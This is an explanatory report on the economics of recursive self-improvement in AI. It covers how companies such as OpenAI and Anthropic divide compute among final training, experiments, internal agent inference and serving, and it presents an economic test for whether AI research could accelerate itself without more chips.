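# The economics of recursive self-improvement: how dividing computing power between training, experiments and customers shapes the pace of AI progress

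## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does it depend on computing power?

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. For most of the history of AI, people wrote the code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results. But at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). People at the company still choose most of the problems to work on.

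In recursive self-improvement, a company uses its current AI model to look for better training algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. Better algorithms let the same chips produce a better model. The company then uses that model to continue the search, and it finds improvements that the previous model would have missed, or finds them sooner.

Researchers track the middle step by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Compute is short for computing power and can be counted in arithmetic operations, chips, chip-hours or money. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, reaching the same capability takes half the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from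 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. AI systems contributed little to research for most of those years, so fast algorithmic progress does not prove that the loop is strong.

### Why automating research need not cause an explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But such a machine could design better ones without setting off an explosion.

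Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, that they double the efficiency of its algorithms in one year, and that this doubling lets the same chips do research twice as fast. The time to the next doubling then depends on how much more research it takes. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, doublings keep arriving once a year. If each takes four times as much, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. If each takes one and a half times as much, for example, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. Economists call the underlying problem ideas becoming harder to find, and Cunningham and colleagues give it as one reason why Good's conclusion may not follow.

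Their other reason is bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up part of a process can speed up the whole only so much. If AI systems made half of all research work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go only twice as fast overall. Anthropic has had a mild case of this, as human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. Full automation would remove the need for human review, but AI systems would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for chips to run them on.

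### Competing definitions

Authors agree that "recursive self-improvement" refers to feedback from what AI models can do to how fast models improve, but they disagree about how strong or complete that feedback must be. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some well-known people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way. But the definition would also cover almost any other technology, since, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, nearly all technologies contribute something to their own improvement.

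Anthropic uses the term much more strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company says no such system exists yet. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that account, has used the term in two senses elsewhere. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of sixty years of usage, quotes both Clark's "maximalist" sense, the autonomous successor, and his "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

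Other writers focus more on how progress grows than on who does the work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each generation of models brings a bigger improvement than the last and friction does not cancel the gains. He accepts that models now do part of the work of improving models, but expects friction, including fights within companies over chips, to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

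The term also has an older meaning. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen recalls that in 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Compute matters little in that version, because a program that edits itself in memory might need little beyond the chips it already uses. In today's version, the improvements come through successor systems, and training each one takes compute.

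Recursive self-improvement has so many meanings that two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid it as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. This report uses the same test. People can still work in the laboratory as long as their number stays the same, and acceleration that a company has bought with more chips does not count. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes a similar distinction with a different model and concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company with a huge budget can progress quickly without such a loop, and a loop that has only just begun to amplify itself may look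 like ordinary progress for some time.

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, with chips and human staff held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities become infinite in finite time. Here the term covers any such acceleration, however long it lasts.

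### Four uses of compute

If AI systems did all the research, its pace would depend on how much compute they had and on how quickly they found ways to use it better. Anthropic describes full recursive self-improvement in nearly those terms. The company says that running an experiment already takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. People chose the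 problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves, and the resource they used was mostly chip time.

An AI company has four uses for its chips. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experimental compute goes on testing ideas, on trial runs and on models that never reach the public. Internal inference means running finished models as researchers and engineers inside the company. It has become a real expense: by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of compute a day on AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported from the company's own figures. Serving means running models for customers, who pay for it. At any moment the four must add up to the stock of chips:

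final training + experiments + internal inference + serving = all chips

The first three together make up research compute. The identity is simple bookkeeping. It assumes that any chip can do any of the four jobs, which is only roughly true, but it still rules out many possibilities. A hypothetical laboratory with 100 units of compute, which later sections also use, illustrates this. Its round numbers are made up, and the next section describes how real companies divide their chips.

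| Use of compute | What the laboratory gets from it | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The next model it releases | 10 |
| Experiments | Knowledge of which ideas work | 45 |
| Internal inference | AI researchers and engineers | 5 |
| Serving | Revenue from customers | 40 |

Suppose the managers want twice as many AI researchers. They can move 5 units from serving to internal inference, which reduces their capacity for customers by an eighth. Running twice as many experiments would take another 45 units, but shutting down the rest of the customer business would free only 35. With a fixed stock of chips, this laboratory can easily double its AI workforce, but to double its experiments it would also have to take chips from the final training run or from the AI workforce. Better algorithms may allow more experiments on the same 45 units, if they reduce the computing power each trial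 run needs.

Computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research, but it brings in revenue that pays for the next chips. A laboratory that sharply cut the computing power it used for customers would have more for research this year and perhaps less in later years.

### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Whether the shortage of experiments matters depends on how much each input contributes to research. Economists measure an input's contribution by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute raises research output by 0.6%, the elasticity is 0.6. If it stayed at 0.6 over a larger range, doubling experimental compute would raise output by about 52%, because 2 to the power 0.6 is roughly 1.52. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration comes from combining the elasticities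 for each step of the feedback loop, from better algorithms to better models and back to research.

Elasticities are not necessarily constant. Inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do, and substitutes when more of one can replace the other. The invented laboratory, ignoring its human staff, uses 45 units for experiments and 5 for internal inference, which runs its AI researchers. If the two inputs are strict complements, with each unit of internal inference needing nine units of experiments to test the AI researchers' ideas, doubling internal inference from 5 to 10 adds nothing to research output. If they are perfect substitutes, unit for unit, the same increase raises the total from 50 to 55 and research output by 10%. A common intermediate assumption, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, keeps the elasticities constant. With elasticities of 0.9 for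 experiments and 0.1 for internal inference, doubling internal inference raises output by about 7%.

The gap between these cases widens with larger increases in internal inference. A tenfold increase still adds nothing under strict complements, but it adds about 26% under Cobb–Douglas and 90% under perfect substitutes. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be a similarly large change, with much more AI labour but the same chips to test its ideas on.

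The models differ on how a shortage of chips would affect recursive self-improvement. In Burtsev's simplest version, more compute speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. Cunningham and colleagues allow experiments and AI capability to be complements, in which case a lack of experimental compute weakens the feedback itself, because a smarter model adds less to research when chips for experiments are scarce. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because Burtsev's model includes a term for the fraction of each potential gain that survives the development process, and he notes that limited capacity for experiments can shrink that fraction as the volume of research grows.

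### The cost-share rule

Outsiders can seldom measure an elasticity inside an AI company directly, but they may be able to learn what the company spends. Under certain conditions that is enough, because an input's elasticity equals its cost share, the fraction of the budget spent on it.

The conditions are that the company minimises its costs and that research has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles the output. A company that minimises its costs moves money between inputs until the last unit of spending on each one adds the same amount of research. In the invented laboratory, the last unit of experiments therefore adds as much research as the last unit of internal inference. With constant returns, the 50 units together account for all the output, so each contributes 2%. Internal inference uses 5 units, so raising it by 1% adds 0.05 units and yields 0.1% more research.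 Its elasticity is therefore 0.1, the same as its share of the 50 units. The same calculation gives 0.9 for experiments.

In symbols, let *R* be research output, *X* the quantity of an input and *p* its price. Minimising costs makes *p* proportional to ∂*R*/∂*X* for every input, and constant returns make the sum of *X* · ∂*R*/∂*X* over all inputs equal to *R*. It follows that

*pX* / total spending = (∂*R*/∂*X*) · (*X*/*R*)

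where the left side is the cost share and the right side is the elasticity. Total spending has to cover everything that goes into research. If the laboratory's staff cost as much as its 50 units of chips, internal inference has a share of 0.05 and not 0.1. Serving stays out of the sum, because what it produces is revenue.

The rule fails when a company does not minimise its costs. Managers who fund too many experiments out of habit will make experiments look more productive than they are. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still shows what the company believes each input is worth, which is useful evidence, though beliefs can be wrong. The rule also fails when a company cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. An extra chip is then worth more than it costs, so the share of the budget spent on chips understates their elasticity. The comparison between experiments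 and internal inference still holds, because managers can always move a chip from one to the other.

Without constant returns, the shares give only the ratio of the elasticities, not their sizes. If 1% more of every input yields only 0.8% more research, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work, the laboratory's elasticities are 0.72 and 0.08. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining research effort as an index with constant returns and accounting for duplication in a separate step that converts effort into discoveries.

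Large changes are a harder problem for anyone forecasting an explosion. All three versions of the invented laboratory (strict complements, Cobb–Douglas and perfect substitutes) are consistent with the same split of 45 and 5. An observer could not tell from its accounts which version is true, or whether ten times as many AI researchers would raise its output by 90% or not at all.

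## How do AI companies divide their computing power now?

No AI company publishes all four shares of its compute. Outsiders can work out some of them from stock-market filings, press reports and estimates of how much compute known models took to train. In every measured case, final training runs take a minority of research compute, usually a small one. The split between research and serving customers varies much more, between companies and from year to year.

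### Research and serving

The oldest usable figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the company's total cloud bill as $6.8 billion, which leaves roughly $2 billion for serving customers. Because that $2 billion is calculated by subtraction, it carries the errors of both the other figures.

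In 2025, OpenAI's cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion, of which about $8 billion went to research. Research spending grew by some 60%, but spending on serving customers more than quadrupled, so research's share of the total fell from about three-quarters to about half.

The best evidence for 2026 is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on October 26 before the company sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates the split from the accounts. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Running Claude for paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total. Free access cost at most another $640 million, by the outlet's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving,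 in the sense used here, includes free users because they occupy chips just as paying users do, so it took up to 34% of the total.

A year earlier, the same calculation put research's share at only a little over half. Anthropic's research share therefore rose while OpenAI's fell. Lack of demand doesn't explain Anthropic's increase, since the company told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded its compute. It also described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could presumably have moved some research chips to serving customers, but it does not disclose how it decides the split.

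Before the filing, the standard estimate for Anthropic came from Epoch AI, which used reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. It put research compute at $4.1 billion in 2025 and serving at $2.7 billion, a split of 60 to 40. Epoch inferred the serving figure from The Information's report of a 40% gross margin on projected revenue of $4.5 billion, taking the other 60% of revenue to be the cost of inference. Epoch called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, but they hold up fairly well. A 60% research share for the whole of 2025 lies between the filing's figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Epoch's total of $6.8 billion was a little lower than the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025 given in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which is based on a draft of the prospectus.

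The table compares these figures with those of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts for their own stock market listings in January 2026. Its serving figures include free access.

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $2 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
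| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at most $1.1 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to the two companies' models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the chips that do this work, which Epoch estimates made up about 10% of its compute in 2025, and they appear in its accounts. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, and Epoch leaves them out. Those chips may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If they did, and all of them count as serving, serving took about 60% of the compute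 behind OpenAI's models in 2025. But OpenAI could not have reassigned those chips to research, so the count that excludes them better reflects the choices its managers had.

### The share of final training runs

Company accounts usually combine final training runs with other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates the two for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For OpenAI, it uses Epoch's earlier estimate that the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million in 2024, or 9.6% of research compute spending. The rest went to work such as trial runs at various scales, basic research and generating synthetic data (training material written by AI models).

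That was one company in one year. The two Chinese listings allowed a check, because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on research compute and had also published most of their models. MiniMax reported $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over a period that Denain and Wu give as twelve months. To find out how much of this went on final runs, the two researchers took estimates of the arithmetic operations needed to train each model, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted them to dollars:

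cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can theoretically do per second. For the H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, it is about 989 trillion. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed which a training run achieves in practice. Dividing a run's total operations by peak speed, utilisation and 3,600 (the number of seconds in an hour) gives the chip-hours it needs. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation needs about 1.1 million H800 chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. At 15% utilisation, the same run costs $3.7 million.

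Neither company publishes its utilisation or the price it pays, so Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew a utilisation and a price at random from plausible ranges, calculated the total cost of the final runs, and repeated this 50,000 times to see how much the total varied. For most kinds of training, four draws in five gave a utilisation between 15% and 35% and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Within each draw they applied the same values to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in the assumed price therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction instead of averaging out.

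They also matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, to allow for the delay between paying for research and releasing its results. Their definition of a final run covers both a model's initial training and the later stages that refine it. Where a company released both a base model and a refined version, they counted the base model's training once.

The estimated final-run share is 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure is less certain, since much of it depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but that is too low as a corrected estimate because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. MiniMax's total may also be too small. In a separate breakdown of the company's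 accounts, Epoch estimated $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost exactly what Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns or leases for itself, so its true final-run share is probably a little below 12.3%.

The shares could be higher if chips run at lower utilisation than assumed during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Utilisation is low in this stage because much of the work consists of generating answers. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the lower range, the same reinforcement learning takes two to five times as much chip time. The difference matters most for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning, but only a large error would turn a share of 12% or 23% into a majority.

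Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that followers need less exploration than leaders. A company behind the frontier can avoid many failed experiments by reading what others publish, training on the outputs of stronger models, or learning that something is possible, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai does not fit, as its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to tell, and the MiniMax result might only reflect an expensive video model.

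### Why dollars and operations give different shares

A company that rents a chip pays the same for an idle hour as for a busy one. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, because a job fails, a researcher stops to find a bug, or the next trial is not ready when the last one ends. Engineers preparing a final run work hard to keep every chip busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, so experiments' share of spending is larger than their share of the computation performed.

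If final runs kept their chips twice as busy as other research does, OpenAI's final runs in 2024, which made up 9.6% of spending, would account for about 17% of the operations. MiniMax's, which made up 22.6% of spending, would account for 37%. The factor of two is an illustration, since Denain and Wu do not estimate the gap.

Spending is the better measure for deciding how to divide a fixed stock of chips, because a chip waiting for someone to restart a failed experiment is unavailable to customers, however little arithmetic it does. The cost-share rule from the previous section also uses spending. But a company might be able to run more experiments on the same chips by reducing this idle time, without changing its algorithms. AI agents may already be helping to reduce it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, according to staff, coding agents excel at troubleshooting the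 company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems.

### AI agents inside the company

Internal inference has changed faster than any other use. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. If the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, coding agents took almost nothing from experiments. If it rose from 0.2% to 20%, they were using a fifth of all research compute. The only firm conclusion about the level is that the share started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%.

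The growth also does not mean that experiments got less compute. OpenAI's total compute was rising quickly, so experiments could have had a smaller share of it and still got more chips than before. The growth does not show how much research the agents added either, because a company can spend more on a tool well before it learns what the tool is worth.

The statement does provide some evidence about elasticities, however. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, a company that minimises its costs spends a constant fraction of its budget on each input, however cheap or plentiful that input becomes. A 100-fold change in six months is hard to reconcile with constant elasticities. Either the agents improved so much that the research process itself changed, or they were replacing other inputs, or the company had been using far too few of them and was catching up. Probably all three played a part, which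 is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that hold one month's share fixed.

OpenAI's September 2026 report measures researchers' use of agents in dollars, not as a share of computing power. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which overstates the company's own cost if those prices include a profit. Use was also very uneven, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day. Willison (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the median was near zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that the jump after July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

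These figures allow a rough estimate of coding agents' share of research compute. If spending per researcher follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few people spend far more than the rest, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800 a day. If the research organisation has 1,000 people who each work 250 days a year, their agents would use nearly $1 billion of inference a year at customer prices. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if half of that went to research, as in 2025, coding agents would account for about 4% of research compute. The number of staff is a guess, and doubling it would double the estimate. Using OpenAI's own costs instead of customer prices would lower the estimate. Still, a few per cent looks more likely than a fifth, at least for August.

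The agents' contribution looks much larger when measured in time. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But hours of agent work are a poor guide to compute, since an agent may spend much of an hour waiting for a program to finish.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, so the growth in agents had not crowded out experiments, although OpenAI notes that it had much more compute available than in 2025. The two uses rose together, as one would expect if agents help people set up more trials and the company has the chips to run them. It is unclear from this what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing.

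The same report contains a small natural experiment on how easily chips move between jobs. On August 7 OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work covered by the report, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocations to other models rose by 17% from a larger base, which offset about 85% of the loss. This supports the assumption that chips can change jobs, but the evidence covers only similar jobs within research. Moving chips between research and serving customers could be harder.

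### How many chips each developer uses

How much research a company can do depends on the size of its chip fleet as well as the share it gives to research. Half of a large fleet may support more experiments than two-thirds of a small one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five leading developers at the end of 2025, counting chips they rent and chips they or their parent companies own. Epoch measures different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second relative to Nvidia's H100.

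| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the first four. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave a close result, 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch had to start from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened its error range for this estimate because a competitor may have reasons to misstate such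 a number.

Google and Meta are also hard to estimate, because both use AI chips for much besides their frontier laboratories. Google rents many of them to other companies, and Meta uses a large part of its fleet to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch estimated each parent company's working fleet and multiplied it by the share it thought the laboratory received. That share was 46% for DeepMind (range 32% to 67%) and 52% for Meta's laboratory (range 33% to 81%). Epoch admits that these shares involve a good deal of guesswork. SpaceXAI is easier to estimate, since nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis whose size is fairly well known. Epoch's documentation gives 635,000 for SpaceXAI and the announcement gives 615,000, a difference well within the error range.

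Multiplying each company's fleet by the share used for research gives a rough estimate of its research chips. OpenAI used half of its fleet for research, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic divided its chips the way it divided its spending, 60% of its fleet, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents, went to research. The evidence for DeepMind is only indirect. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, and Epoch infers from this that DeepMind's research had on the order of a million H100-equivalents. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. Epoch finds that hard to reconcile with Google's statement that around half of its compute served the cloud business, because DeepMind also has to run its models for users of Google's consumer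 products.

All these counts are a year old, and the fleets have changed a great deal since. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres, which held about 280,000 H100-equivalents and had until then been counted as SpaceXAI's. In the third quarter Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the whole first half, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The split between research and serving for those months is not yet public.

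### Which shares remain unpublished

Among frontier companies, the only estimate of the share of computing power used for final training runs is OpenAI's for 2024. Anthropic's figure of at least 66% for the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's figure of half for 2025 both combine final runs, experiments and internal inference. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have not published even how they divide computing power between research and serving customers.

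Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the three biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve by releasing data. A company that released these figures would also have to explain how it defines each category. For example, companies generate synthetic data by running finished models, but they do so to train the next model, and Denain and Wu count this work with experiments and other research. A company's internal inference could look several times larger or smaller depending on how it classifies such work.

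In the previous section's hypothetical lab, experiments use nine times as much compute as internal inference. At OpenAI, if final training runs still take a tenth of research compute and coding agents take the 4% estimated above, other research uses about 20 times as much compute as the agents. That figure combines a 2024 estimate with a guess about the number of staff, and no company has published a better one.

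## When would AI research speed itself up without more chips?

If AI systems did all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubled their output, progress could speed up without more chips. This would happen whenever each doubling of efficiency took less than twice as much research as the last. But people still do much of the work at AI companies, and nobody knows how much faster research goes when a company's models improve. A test using today's data has to account for both the human work and this uncertainty.

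Economists build such tests on an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century although the number of researchers kept rising. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and ^ means "to the power of". The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery. It is below 1 if teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, for example, doubling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate.

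As long as β is above zero and research effort stays fixed, growth slows down, which is the usual pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research.

For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so outsiders can estimate it without knowing either exponent. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and with a return of about 1.7, it takes one and a half times as much.

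### Adding AI capability

Even with chips and staff fixed, research effort can grow because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues add both of these effects to the Jones equation.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Let κ be the percentage by which this raises capability, and ρ the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability raises research effort. Research effort then rises by ρκ%, which speeds up discovery by λρκ%. Meanwhile the remaining ideas have become harder to find, which slows growth by β%. Growth accelerates if the gain exceeds the loss, that is, if λρκ is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the test:

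(λ/β) × ρ × κ > 1

AI research speeds itself up without more chips only if the product of three quantities exceeds one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. This product can be called the strength of the feedback loop. Because the quantities are multiplied, a low value for any one of them can keep the product below one.

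The test combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single index of research effort. This lets economists use the record of human research to predict what AI research would achieve, but it assumes that returns diminish at the same rate for both.

AI research could pass the test at one moment and later stop accelerating. AI systems might improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, and the others would then become the bottleneck. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills, such as optimising code, than across all useful work.

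### The 15% threshold

To quantify the test, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues define capability so that each one-point gain on the index raises it by the same proportion.

They set the return to research at 1, because their sources suggest that algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

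The only missing number is how much research effort rises with capability. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means roughly 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

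The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise research effort almost twelvefold.

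Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, though the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

The return of 1 depends on efficiency growing threefold a year. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which used data on 231 language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance fell between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only the initial stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

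Other estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Ho reviews them, including a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and another by Scher. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
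| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because public data are scarce. One method measures how fast training compute falls among models with similar scores, but few models qualify. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that efficiency grows 244 million-fold a year. The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho's version assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the error could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

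It is also somewhat unclear what the estimates measure. At tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the gap, and that some gains appear only in large training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found.

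Some of the improvement in data comes from distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so this part of measured progress would help it less in an explosion than the yearly averages suggest. But most estimates also miss much of the progress in the later stages of training, because companies rarely publish how much compute those stages use.

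### How the verdict changes

Replacing threefold growth with tenfold reverses Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. Growth rates enter as logarithms, so this change roughly doubles the return to research. This report's own calculations, in the table below, keep the slope of 6.5 and the gain of 9% per point and change only the two growth rates.

| Efficiency grows per year | Research effort grows per year | Return to research | Threshold per point | Strength of the loop |
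|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 3× | 5× | 0.7 | 23% | 0.38 |

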